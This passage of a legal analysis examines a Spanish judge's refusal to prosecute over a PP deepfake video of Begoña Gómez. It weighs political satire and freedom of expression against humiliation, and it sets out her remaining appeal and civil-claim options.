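Gómez's activity was also political. Someone who campaigns for a party enters a contest with its rivals, unlike a private person who goes back to work after an insult. The European Court of Human Rights has long expected people who enter political debate to tolerate harsher criticism than others. This bears on the judge's point about freedom of expression, because it concerns how much mockery Gómez had to accept, but it does not show that she was unaffected by it.

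Her continued campaigning is therefore good evidence that the PP did not drive her out of public life, but only weak evidence about whether she was humiliated. A judge could have tested humiliation better by watching the video and asking whether a reasonable person in Gómez's position would find it degrading to be shown confessing in her own voice. De Torres might well have answered no, since the deepfake Gómez is fully clothed, says one mildly sarcastic sentence and repeats an accusation that had been in the newspapers for two years.

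### Political criticism and freedom of expression

The refusal probably did not depend on Gómez's campaigning in November. The article requires an advert or a false profile, and the video may have been neither. Freedom of expression may also have protected it, whether or not she campaigned.

Spanish judges have a strong reason to consider freedom of expression before they open a case, because the Constitutional Court has repeatedly warned that the threat of criminal punishment can deter people from legitimate criticism. In 2020 it annulled the prison sentence of the singer César Strawberry for tweets about terrorism because the Supreme Court had not given his freedom of expression enough weight. The PP's video was far milder than his tweets, and it came from an opposition party a few weeks before an election. A criminal investigation would have burdened the party even if it had ended without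 charges.

The weak point in the judge's reasoning is the description of the video as "criticism". The Constitution protects opinions more broadly than statements of fact, which it protects only if the speaker took reasonable care to check them. The claim that Gómez owes her chair to her husband is an opinion with some factual basis, but the claim that she admits this would be a false statement of fact. To treat the video as criticism, the judge had to accept that viewers would not take the admission literally.

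Rodríguez Corchado's headline describes the decision as protecting electoral satire, which suggests that she did accept this, the usual way to read a parody. The deepfake experiments give a reason for caution, because many participants relied on a confession they knew to be fake. Still, a risk that some viewers will be influenced is a poor basis for a criminal conviction, because it would apply to much ordinary satire and a party could not know in advance how much influence was too much.

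This ground applies more widely than the one about campaigning, which covers only Gómez. If the video was protected political criticism, the same is probably true of most of the other five confessions, and of similar videos in later campaigns. Díez's line is the most likely exception, because it accuses her of organising an attack on a judge. But De Torres's decision is a single judge's order and does not bind other courts.

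### What Gómez and the others can still do

Gómez could ask De Torres to reconsider within three days of receiving the order, or appeal to the provincial court within five. Someone who has only filed a denuncia would normally first have to join the case, with a lawyer. No appeal is known. If she received the order on the day the press reported it, she still had until at least December 8.

A civil claim under the 1982 law on honour and image looks more promising than an appeal. The civil court would not need to find that the video had hounded Gómez or changed her life, so De Torres's argument about the campaign would mainly affect the amount of damages. Freedom of expression would still be a serious obstacle, but the court would weigh it against damages and an order to delete a post rather than a possible prison sentence.

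The decision does not settle whether the AI label was adequate, since a video can break the rules on labelling without being a crime. De Torres also did not have to decide why the Complutense University gave Gómez her chair. The jury in the other case will hear evidence about that.

The courts could still rule differently on Mínguez's complaint. El Plural reported on November 17 that they had not yet ruled on it, and no later decision is known. As a professional politician, Mínguez has to tolerate more mockery than Gómez does, but the PP had less reason to include her.

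José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, José Luis Ábalos and Santos Cerdán are not known to have taken legal action over the video. They had reason to hesitate, since a querella for calumny from any of them would have invited the PP to spend the campaign trying to prove the accusation in court.
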